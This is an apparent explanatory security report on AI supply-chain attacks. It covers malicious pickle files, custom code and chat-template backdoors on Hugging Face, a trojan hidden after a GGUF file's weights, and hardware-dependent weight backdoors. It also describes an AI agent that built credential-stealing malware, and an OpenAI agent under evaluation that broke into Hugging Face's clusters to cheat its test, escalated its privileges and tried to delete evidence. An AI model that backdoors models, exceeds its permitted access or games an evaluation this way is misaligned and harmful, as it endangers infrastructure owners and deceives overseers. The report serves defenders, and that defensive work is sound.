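| Users installed malicious versions within hours | Pin versions with hashes and delay updates |

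Revoking the master key would have been the easiest of these measures for LiteLLM, and doing it in May would have closed the route that the attacker took in October. Deleting a key from a public page doesn't help once somebody has copied it, and automated programs constantly search GitHub for keys. The narrow token would have limited the damage even if LiteLLM had forgotten to revoke the key. An intruder on the agent platform could still have proposed malicious changes, but someone else would have had to approve them.

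Short-lived publishing keys proved less protective than some people expected. Trusted Publishers stop the theft of a publishing key, which is what happened in March. But PyPI only checks that the right pipeline is publishing, and can't detect that somebody has changed where the pipeline gets its code. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed the October release, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid. Mozilla.ai therefore overstates the protection when it claims in its post that Trusted Publishers remove this kind of attack entirely and prevent a compromised developer account from publishing a malicious package.

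Jensen and Wang doubt that the relaxed approval rule was decisive, because the attacker had the owner's token and could have removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens because removing the rule would have left more conspicuous log entries.

They are probably right about what the owner's token could do. But the attacker had made a conspicuous change at least half an hour before the release, switching off the repository's protections. It was between three and four in the morning in California, and nobody intervened. An alert helps only if someone is awake to read it or if it halts the release automatically. The office device would have been a stronger barrier if GitHub settings could not override it, for example if a separate system gave the final permission to publish.

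### Delayed updates and slow patching

The simplest protection for users is to wait before installing new versions. PyPI recommends "dependency cooldowns", which make the installer ignore any version younger than, say, three days. This gives researchers time to find malware and PyPI time to remove it.

Even a one-day waiting period would have been enough here. The March versions of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for about two and a half hours, and the October version for under two. A malicious version of telnyx, another package that TeamPCP attacked in March, lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. Many people watch these popular packages, and malware in an obscure one could survive much longer. Malware could also lie dormant until the usual waiting period has passed.

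Cooldowns work partly because other people don't use them. In March, engineers found the malware because it crashed machines that had installed it, and if everyone had waited three days, nothing would have crashed until the third day. But security researchers also scan new releases as they appear, and one of them reported the October attack 26 minutes after it began. PyPI can also quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it, as it did with telnyx.

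More seriously, a cooldown delays security fixes as well as malware. On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice that LiteLLM users patch immediately. Six days later, anyone who followed that advice by always installing the newest release could have installed version 1.107.0.

LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI has made it more dangerous to delay installing fixes. When a project publishes a fix, anyone can ask a model to compare the old code with the new and identify the flaw it repairs. Attacks used to follow the public announcement of a flaw, but LiteLLM now assumes that they follow the release of the fix. A user who waits three days to install it is therefore exposed to attack during that time.

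To reduce that risk, LiteLLM tried giving some users a fix before making it public. On 6 October it finished repairing a flaw that let outsiders become administrators of gateways running under its enterprise licence. It offered enterprise customers the repaired version through a private registry and did not publish the fix until 27 October. During the trial, LiteLLM had to build and test every release twice, and it extended the secrecy by a week because it struggled to make sure that customers had installed the fix. The trial also coincided with a surge in backports, which are fixes copied into older versions. LiteLLM gave that surge as part of its reason for relaxing its approval rule, which weakened a safeguard against malicious releases.

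Users can delay ordinary updates without delaying security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, which update dependencies automatically, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. This works well when a project announces the flaw and the fix together, but if the fix comes out first, the tools may treat it as an ordinary update and delay it while attackers are already studying it.

A sensible rule for the furniture shop would be to wait a few days before installing ordinary updates, but to install an announced security fix the same day, after checking its exact version and hash against the project's announcement. The shop would first run the fixed version on an isolated machine with no real keys. If the gateway accepts connections only from the shop's own servers, outsiders can't easily reach a flaw in it, so a short delay adds little risk. If the gateway is open to the internet, the shop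 has much less time to install the fix.

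## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

The furniture shop's other large download is its model. A model's folder on Hugging Face contains the weights, settings, often a chat template (a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads) and sometimes Python code. An attacker can misuse the format of the weights file, the Python code, the template, the unread space after the weights, or the weights themselves. Security researchers published examples of all five between 24 and 27 November 2026. Attackers had uploaded four of them to Hugging Face, and the fifth, a backdoor in the weights, was a demonstration.

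### Pickle: a weights file that can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the main library for developing models, adopted it for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another calls that function with values stored in the file. A normal model file uses these instructions to rebuild tables of weights, but a malicious one can fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with the attacker's command. The command then runs while the model loads, before anyone uses it.

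Programmers have warned about the dangers of pickle files since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Attackers have since used pickle models on Hugging Face to steal credentials and open remote connections into victims' machines. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes an early scan of about 760,000 models that found 91 malicious ones.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading it cannot run code from the file. GGUF, which followed in August 2023, is also a data format, and most people who compress models to run on ordinary computers now publish them in it.

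PyTorch still uses pickle, but its "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6, allows only a short list of functions. Some legitimate models need functions that are not on the list. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained a model that the loader rejects. The text-processing library flair turns off the safer loader so that its own models will load.

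Estimates of how common pickle remains depend on which models the researchers counted. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models have clearly moved away from pickle, but the gap between the two figures probably overstates how fast, because the lower figure leaves out older models that people still download and the higher one relies on file extensions, which overcount. Even the recent repositories contain 9,544 pickle files, some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular has 7.2 million downloads a month.

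Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them by risk. Of 8,859 recent files with a label, it marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. Qin and colleagues class all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. Developers will probably start to ignore the caution label because it appears on about a third of the labelled files.

Scanners also miss real attacks, because most compare the functions in a file with a list of forbidden or permitted names. Attackers have hidden one pickle inside another, which worked until scanners began checking beyond the first layer. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes files that make the scanner stop with an error. The most evasive attack in *ShadowPickle* replaces a function that scanners permit with a malicious one of the same name. It evaded the tested scanners 63% of the time, and Pradhan and colleagues believe it is the first attack to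 get past PyTorch's weights-only loader.

DITTO traces a model file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones and assesses their combined effect. In a test, it caught all 92 malicious files and raised false alarms on 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But its developers assembled the test themselves, and no attacker had yet tried to design a file to evade it.

### Custom code and the ARTEX agent

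Some models have an architecture that Hugging Face's Transformers library does not include, so their publishers supply Python files that define it. The library runs these files if the developer turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. The safetensors format does not protect against malicious code in these files, because the code runs before the program reads any weights.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security company JFrog investigated. On 24 November 2026 a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. The model's settings file pointed to Python code that collected an access token for the server's cluster and the server's environment variables, where developers often keep keys. The code then saved the stolen data to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that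 watches for connections to unfamiliar sites might not notice this, since a model server has good reason to contact Hugging Face.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. The agent, ARTEX, is made for attacking computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, ARTEX tested the model on its own machine and in doing so published its API key and database password. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

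The first model also carried the malicious code in two pickle files, and its chat template contained code to break out of the restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates. PyTorch's default loader blocks those pickles and Transformers blocks the template, but some inference servers run templates without that restriction. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights. There was no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data from a real victim.

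Other attackers have also used repositories without a working model. In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security found many fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 that led to cryptocurrency mining (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). One of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

A repository's popularity is poor evidence that it is safe. Claw Times describes a fake OpenAI repository that showed 244,000 downloads. HiddenLayer, which investigated the repository, thinks that the count may be inflated and that software created most of the 667 accounts that liked it.

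The furniture shop can avoid this risk by leaving trust_remote_code off and choosing a model that the standard software supports. If it needs a model with custom code, someone has to read the Python files and pin the download to the exact version they read. The shop can also let its model server download from Hugging Face but block uploads, which would have stopped the ARTEX code from sending anything out.

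### Chat templates that add hidden instructions

A language model takes one continuous text as input. Before every reply, the chat template builds that text and marks which parts come from the developer, the user and the model. Most templates are written in Jinja, a small programming language with conditions and loops, so a template can add different text depending on what the user wrote. An attacker could alter the template of a shop's chatbot so that it adds an instruction to recommend a fake payment page whenever a customer's message contains "refund". The instruction would not appear in the chat window.

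Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well this works. Their attacker downloads an honest GGUF model, changes fewer than ten lines of its template and republishes the file with the weights untouched. In symbols, the altered template T′ works as follows:

T′(m) = p + T(m), if the user's latest message contains t

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

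Here m is the conversation, T the original template, t the trigger phrase and p the hidden instruction. The second line means that, until somebody types the trigger, the model receives exactly the text the original template would have produced.

The experiment tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from one billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, which combined the original or altered template with the presence or absence of the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average. With both the altered template and the trigger, they answered 15% correctly. The altered template alone and the trigger alone each changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.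 The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become "a medical doctor", when the correct answer was a priest.

In another test, the instruction was to include the attacker's web address. The models did so in about 90% of triggered replies when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never did so in untriggered replies. The results were similar in four different programs for running models, as one would expect, because all four run the template before the model receives any input.

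A poisoned template can do more harm when the model controls an agent. Fogel and colleagues had a browser agent buy two items from a mock shop, where the card fields on the checkout page triggered the attack. In all four trials, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In larger tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen's reasoning often stayed on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished.

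On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also made the agent fail every ordinary task, making it impractical. The paper's abstract therefore slightly overstates the result when it says the attack bypassed every defence the benchmarks offered. These defences look for malicious text in users' messages, web pages and tool results, but the template's instruction arrives as part of the system prompt, which they treat as trusted input.

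Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the completed scan shown in their paper raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that classify text.

Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so the shop can extract it from the download and compare it line by line with the one the model's original developer published. Honest republishers also edit templates, so a difference justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack. A scanner can search for the usual pattern, in which the template checks the user's words for a trigger and then adds a system instruction, but attackers can disguise this pattern by encoding the trigger.

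A hub could probably review templates by hand. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but according to Fogel and colleagues these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A small team could read those in a few weeks and then check only new ones. A person would also be more likely than a simple pattern search to flag encoded text as suspicious.

### Mir2k and timdedid: the November 2026 scan

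Nine months after that paper, the method appeared in real attacks. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads in total.

One account, Mir2k, combined a poisoned template with a Windows trojan of about 11 megabytes, hidden at the end of the model file. A GGUF file starts with a header and metadata, including the template, followed by a table of the positions of the tensors, or blocks of weights, and then the weights. Programs that run the model read only the positions in the table, so anything after the last tensor has no effect on the model, and no program warns about it.

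ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people were expecting. The account uploaded "uncensored" models, which have had their refusals removed, to the other two on 22 and 24 November. These models already had the trojan attached, but it could not start by itself, and their templates were clean.

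On 26 November it replaced both templates. The new templates told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows. If the user copied and ran the line, the command extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Anyone who had downloaded a model before that day had the trojan but not the template that would lead them to run it.

The trojan steals passwords saved in browsers, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), it also marks itself as essential to Windows, so stopping it crashes the machine.

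The other account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at people who use agents. Whenever the latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

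Nobody knows how many computers either campaign infected. The headline of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that figure is the number of downloads. As with LiteLLM, downloads are not a reliable measure of victims. A malicious model could infect a computer only if the person who downloaded it also ran the command or gave an agent permission to run one.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. One reason may be size. Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, and the shop's model was 15 gigabytes. Mir2k also compressed the trojan in one of its two models, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise.

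By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of the timdedid model was still available that day on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, by comparing its published hash with the hash of the malicious file. The shop could search its own machines the same way, including for renamed files.

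Safetensors would have blocked half of the Mir2k method. Its loader rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, so a model with a trojan after the last tensor would not load. But a safetensors model keeps its template in a separate text file, which the loader does not check. A poisoned template works just as well there, although a developer can open it in any text editor instead of extracting it from a file of several gigabytes.

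### Weight2Shell: a backdoor that depends on the hardware

An attacker who can train a model can put harmful behaviour in its weights, either directly or through the training data. Every file in the folder may then be free of malicious code. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, makes the problem harder with a backdoor that depends on the computer running the model.

The Weight2Shell attack exploits differences in how computers handle extremely small numbers. In the number formats that models commonly use, numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶ need a special representation, called subnormal. Some systems calculate with subnormal numbers and others replace them with zero. In an example from CertiK, reported in The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ gave 2⁻¹²⁹ on a server with an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor,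 but zero on an Apple Mac.

The difference is too small to matter in an ordinary model, so CertiK trained a model in which it does. Some values in a language model act as gates, multiplying other signals to let them through or shut them off. CertiK first taught a Qwen model to request a tool in reply to a certain greeting. It then trained a gate to suppress that request using a value in the subnormal range. The A100 preserved the value, so the gate suppressed the request and the model returned the greeting. On the Mac the value became zero, so nothing suppressed the request, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened the Calculator app. A real attacker would choose a more harmful command, but it would run only if the agent had permission.

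If the furniture shop tested this model on a rented NVIDIA server and then gave it to staff with Mac laptops, the hash would match on both machines and the tests would have found nothing. CertiK therefore advises developers to audit a model on the hardware where it will run. Even then, the testers would find the problem only if they typed the right greeting.

*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a small Qwen model write code with security flaws whenever it runs on a chosen platform, which could be an NVIDIA, Google, Amazon or Alibaba chip. The backdoor needs no trigger phrase, so ordinary tests on that platform would have a better chance of exposing it if they checked the code for flaws.

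Researchers are also trying to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies three signs that may distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) proposes a two-stage check for adapters. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and read a sample of 753. Unsafe file loading was among the most common problems, and fixes for problems in models and data were scarce and often indirect.

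### What each defence stops

| Defence | Pickle | Custom code | Chat template | Bytes after the weights | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use safetensors | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Keep custom code switched off | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Scan the files | Finds some | Finds some | Finds some | Finds extra data | Experimental |
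| Replace the template with a reviewed one | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Removes Mir2k's trigger | No effect |
| Isolate the model and withhold keys | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm |
| Re-run evaluations | No effect | No effect | Needs the trigger | No effect | May need the trigger and the right hardware |

Isolation is the only measure that helps against all five, because it does not depend on recognising the attack. Pickle files and custom code do their damage as the model loads. If the machine has no keys and no outside connections, there is little for the malicious code to steal and no way to send it out. Isolation protects less once the model is in use, because the shop's assistant has to read customers' messages and answer them. A poisoned template could still add a fake payment link to those answers. The shop would need ordinary code that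 removes links to any site but its own, and it should not let the model run commands.

Re-running evaluations, which the European standard requires, catches careless attackers. Mir2k's armed template would have failed any test, since every answer began with a PowerShell command. The timdedid trigger was so common that almost any set of test questions would include it, but the shop would notice only if the model mentioned the script or tried to run it. Recording the full text that reaches the model, not just the conversation, would reveal the added instruction immediately. Both methods would probably miss a trigger as rare as CertiK's greeting.

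The shop also has to repeat these checks whenever the publisher changes the files. If it had approved a Mir2k model on 24 November and let its servers fetch the newest version, they would have received the armed template two days later. Recording the approved version and its hash, and fetching only that version, would have prevented this, but the approved file would still have contained the trojan.

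Getting the model from its original developer avoids most impostors, but it still relies on the hub to deliver what the developer uploaded. An intruder broke into the hub itself in July 2026, as Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes.

### Five bad models in 3.27 million

The scan read 572,184 chat templates on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, or about one per 114,000 templates. Dividing by all 3,273,389 repositories gives about one in 655,000, which makes Hugging Face look safer because it includes many models, such as image classifiers, that have no chat template for an attacker to poison.

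The five are only the models that this scan could detect. Düzgün was looking for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so the scan would have missed a backdoor in the weights and might have missed a well-disguised template. It also covered a single day. Hugging Face had removed the ARTEX models two days earlier, so they are not among the five.

The early scan found 91 malicious models in about 760,000, or one in 8,400, a rate nearly 80 times higher than the later scan's. The two scans used different methods at different times, and the early one found mostly pickle files, so the difference does not show that the hub has become 80 times safer. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of how common malicious models are in general.

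The November scan had limits, but it covered every public repository and its count was low. Düzgün found no earlier public report of a trojan placed after the last tensor and combined with a template switched on later. Both findings suggest that attackers had only begun to use the method. The low count is weak evidence about the future, because copying the method takes little skill. An attacker needs only an account and a model to republish, not access to the training process.

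Risk also varies widely across the hub. All five malicious models were advertised as uncensored versions of well-known ones. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags of that kind in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). If the number was similar in November, about one in 1,300 was malicious in a way the scan could detect, roughly 500 times the rate for the whole hub. The furniture shop doesn't need an uncensored model, so it can avoid them all.

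## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent that no human was directing uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face that attacked the company's own machines rather than the people who download from the site. The agent gained administrator rights over several internal clusters, the groups of computers that run the company's services. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had caused the intrusion during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

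Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on its test. The agent had apparently worked out that the hub might hold the solutions, according to the company's timeline of the attack, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

### Why a hub opens the datasets people upload

Hugging Face opens the datasets it hosts so visitors can view and search the rows before downloading anything. People upload data in many formats, so machines called workers convert it automatically. Anyone with an account can therefore give the company's production machines a file to process.

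A worker reads a dataset by running a loader, a program that follows a configuration the uploader supplies. The agent exploited the loader in two ways.

One used HDF5, a format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can point to another file that holds some of its contents, which is useful for very large datasets. The agent's dataset pointed to files on the worker, so the worker read them and returned their contents as if they were data. This gave the agent the worker's source code and environment variables, which included passwords and tokens.

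Hugging Face let the loader fetch remote data only from approved web addresses, and this safeguard had already blocked the agent's attempts to get credentials over the network, according to the security company Elastic. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the rule did not cover files on the worker.

The other method let the agent run its own code. The loader processed part of the configuration as a template in Jinja, the language most chat templates are written in, and did not restrict what the template could do. The agent wrote a template that ran Python commands on the worker.

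Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described both methods as ways of running code. The later timeline shows that the HDF5 method only read files. Reading files was enough to expose passwords, and a monitoring tool that looked only for unexpected programs would have missed it.

The furniture shop would have the same weakness if it opened its labelling contractor's files on the machine that stores its inference provider's key. It should convert the files on a separate machine with no keys or internet access, let the loader read only the dataset's folder, and wipe the machine after each job.

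### From one worker to several clusters

The agent extended its access mainly by using credentials it found along the way. From inside the worker, it could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives rented machines their credentials. It used credentials from this service to pose as the machine hosting the worker and request more tokens. It also found a signing key among the cluster's stored secrets and could then issue valid tokens of its own.

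The agent made most of its progress on Saturday 11 July. That evening it took full control of one machine, spread to eleven, and joined the company's private network with a key it had obtained. At 22:43 UTC it used a stolen credential that gave it administrator rights on several clusters. The credential belonged to a shared account that had those rights only because of a setup error. The agent also used a compromised GitHub app to get permission to change the company's source code.

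In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face concedes that a capable human attacker could have found the same flaws. The agent differed from a human attacker in how many things it tried. Most of its attempts failed, and many were wasteful. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes it running one attack against six copies of the same program within six minutes and getting the same result each time.

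About two-thirds of the recorded actions happened on the Saturday and Sunday. The company's monitoring system connected the warning signs but did not alert the staff on call, according to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. The security team cut off the agent's network access on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

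### What the agent read and what it left unchanged

On 16 July Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had not yet established whether customers' data was affected. The timeline of 27 July gave the answer and the results of further checks. In the table, Spaces are apps that users host on the hub.

| What Hugging Face examined | What it found |
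|---|---|
| Customers' datasets | The agent read five, which held solutions to security tests |
| Other public models, datasets and Spaces | No sign of tampering |
| Published container images and packages | Their hashes matched the expected ones |
| Source code | The agent could change it, but the review found no unauthorised changes |
| The dataset server's internal database | The agent read it but changed nothing, and network records rule out bulk copying |
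| Customer records | The agent read only technical data about searches of datasets |

The evidence is strongest for the images and packages, because a matching hash shows that a file has not changed. Finding no sign of tampering is weaker evidence, because it depends on how complete the company's records are. HiddenLayer found that the agent had altered a container image for an unknown purpose. This is consistent with Hugging Face's result if the company does not publish that image.

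Outside investigators later found that the exposure of internal information went beyond the five datasets. The agent had stored its tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories, and HiddenLayer retrieved 510 files from two of them. The stolen data included details of Hugging Face's internal systems, a cloud credential that was still valid when the agent uploaded it, and a database credential with no expiry date. Hugging Face's malware scanning had also sent copies to VirusTotal, which shares files with security researchers, so deleting the repositories would not have removed every copy.

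In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported that the agents had also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages. Its investigators decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code and data, some containing Hugging Face keys, from public links. Hugging Face did not know about these links, which had been online for over two months, but it told the investigators that it had seen the same material elsewhere and had revoked all the keys in July.

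Revoking credentials quickly therefore mattered more than finding every copy. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking the Hugging Face credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already revoked them. LiteLLM, by contrast, left its exposed master key working for 136 days.

### Reconstructing the attack from its logs

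Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions the agent took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. The agent may have taken others that Hugging Face could not recover.

While stopping the attack, staff retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside machine it had used as a base. To reconstruct the attack, they compared these with Hugging Face's logs from the dataset workers and other systems. The agent's logs contained the commands it had sent, and Hugging Face's logs helped establish what those commands had done.

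A second set is useful because intruders often delete records. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October did so within minutes, and Swarm traces found that these agents also tried to remove evidence. The furniture shop should send copies of its logs to a separate system where its everyday accounts can add entries but cannot change or delete them. It also has to keep those copies confidential.

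At one minute per action, a person would need 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the logs. The agent had split up, scrambled and compressed much of the stolen data, so a plain search found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Staff found the rest by recovering the agent's key and reversing the process. If they had revoked only the credentials found by the plain search, many of the others might have kept working.

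Hugging Face used language models to do this in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026). Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

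Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. Vetting a new model is harder during an attack, especially if the attack is on the hub that supplies it.

Investigators can misread even a complete log. Rob Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, reports that the records contained the agent's rambling text and scattered test code that looked just like real malware. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to decide which files were dangerous. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, also credits the large-scale replacement of credentials for the successful response.

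### What a developer who uses the hub can do

As a precaution, Hugging Face recommended that all its users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. The furniture shop should create a new token, switch its servers to it, revoke the old one and confirm that the old one no longer works. If the shop keeps its fine-tuned model in a private repository on the hub, someone with a stolen token that has write access could replace that model. The shop's servers only need to download, so their token should be read-only.

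The shop can download its model again and compare the hash with the one it recorded when it approved the file. This check does not depend on Hugging Face's account of the attack, but it works only if the shop recorded that hash before 9 July and kept it somewhere other than the hub. If the shop first downloaded the model on 12 July, it needs an older copy from someone else, or a hash that the original laboratory published on its own site.

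The shop should keep a **mirror**, which is its own copy of the files it uses. Ten approved versions of a 15-gigabyte model take up 150 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. With a mirror, the shop could have disconnected from the hub in July and kept its assistant running. The shop should add only approved versions. It also has to watch for warnings, because a mirror can go on supplying a malicious model after the hub has removed it.

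The shop should find another source for the model files in advance and check that the hashes match. The original laboratory may offer the same files on its own site or another hub. Some alternative sites may only pass on files from Hugging Face, and those will not help when it is down. If the model itself turns out to be bad, the shop needs a different model, which it must test beforehand with its system prompt.

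### The risks and benefits of one large hub

When much of the field relies on one hub, a single intrusion could affect a large part of it. The attack could have been much worse if the agent had tried to do more than find test answers. It had administrator rights on several clusters and permission to change source code. HiddenLayer found that the agent's tools went far beyond what it needed to find the answers, and included some for searching disk backups. An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor might have tried to alter popular models or the software that delivers them. Hugging Face's other safeguards might have stopped that, but this attack did not test them fully.

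Concentration also gives attackers a reason to target the hub. The agent went to Hugging Face because it expected the solutions to be there, and it would have had less reason to attack a small site with a few hundred models.

Few small hubs could have responded as well as Hugging Face did. It had staff working around the clock, software that connected warnings from different systems, enough computing power to run a large model on its own logs, and the means to rebuild a third of its infrastructure. Some of its ordinary protections also worked. According to Crosley's *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, network restrictions kept the agent out of the production database.

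Obscurity may also protect small hubs less than it used to. HiddenLayer points out that defenders have long assumed that attackers must ration their time, whereas this agent could keep going through thousands of failed attempts. If attacks become that easy to repeat, an attacker can try many small sites as well as one large one. A developer that spreads its models over five hubs would limit the damage from any one intrusion, but would have five suppliers to assess and five sets of tokens to protect.

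Hugging Face made basic mistakes despite its size. It had a shared account with excessive rights, long-lived credentials and workers that could reach the metadata service. It blocked that access across the whole cluster only after the attack.

For most developers, a large hub is still the better place to get models, as long as it doesn't hold their only copy of the files or their only record of the hashes. The furniture shop cannot make Hugging Face more secure, but it can use some disk space to store its own copies of the model files so that its servers don't depend on the hub every time they start.

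## Model signing: proving who published a model and that it is unchanged

After the July intrusion, the furniture shop could check its model only against a hash that it or someone else had saved. If the publisher had signed the model, the shop could have checked the signature instead, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), published that June, describes the format the tool uses.

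### One signature for a whole folder

A model is a folder of files, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over the whole collection. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine this month's weights with last year's chat template, and both signatures would still be valid.

The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. The manifest has a standard form, so the same files always produce the same manifest. The tool signs the manifest with a private key, then saves the manifest, the signature and any certificate needed for verification in a small separate file. Signing doesn't change the model's files, so it works with any format.

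After downloading the model, the user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest. The model passes only if every file matches. A computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second needs 30 seconds for the shop's 15-gigabyte model. For much larger models, the tool can hash several files at once or split a file into portions.

A toy model has three files, each containing a single digit. An attacker changes one byte, turning the 3 in the chat template into a 4. The table shows the first eight characters of each file's SHA-256 hash.

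| File | Signed content | Hash in manifest | Downloaded content | Hash of download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 6b86b273 | 1 | 6b86b273 |
| Settings | 2 | d4735e3a | 2 | d4735e3a |
| Chat template | 3 | 4e074085 | 4 | 4b227777 |

The last row doesn't match, so the whole model fails verification. The attacker could change the manifest to list the new hash, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match it. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key, but that valid signature would come from someone other than the publisher.

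The shop therefore has to specify whose signature it expects. This is why the tool has a default setting for signing but none for verifying, according to documentation from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. The shop's software must also reject models that have no signature, or an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the signature file.

By default, the tool ignores only the files that the version-control program git keeps for its own use, but publishers and users can make it ignore others. One example in the documentation ignores the README file, which on Hugging Face is the model card. An attacker could then rewrite the card, perhaps to add a malicious installation command, and the model would still pass verification.

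### Whom the shop has to trust

OMS lets the publisher choose what kind of key to use, and the simplest is a plain key pair. The shop must then trust that it has the publisher's real public key and that nobody has stolen the private one. A thief's signatures would pass as the publisher's until the publisher warned its users and gave them a new key.

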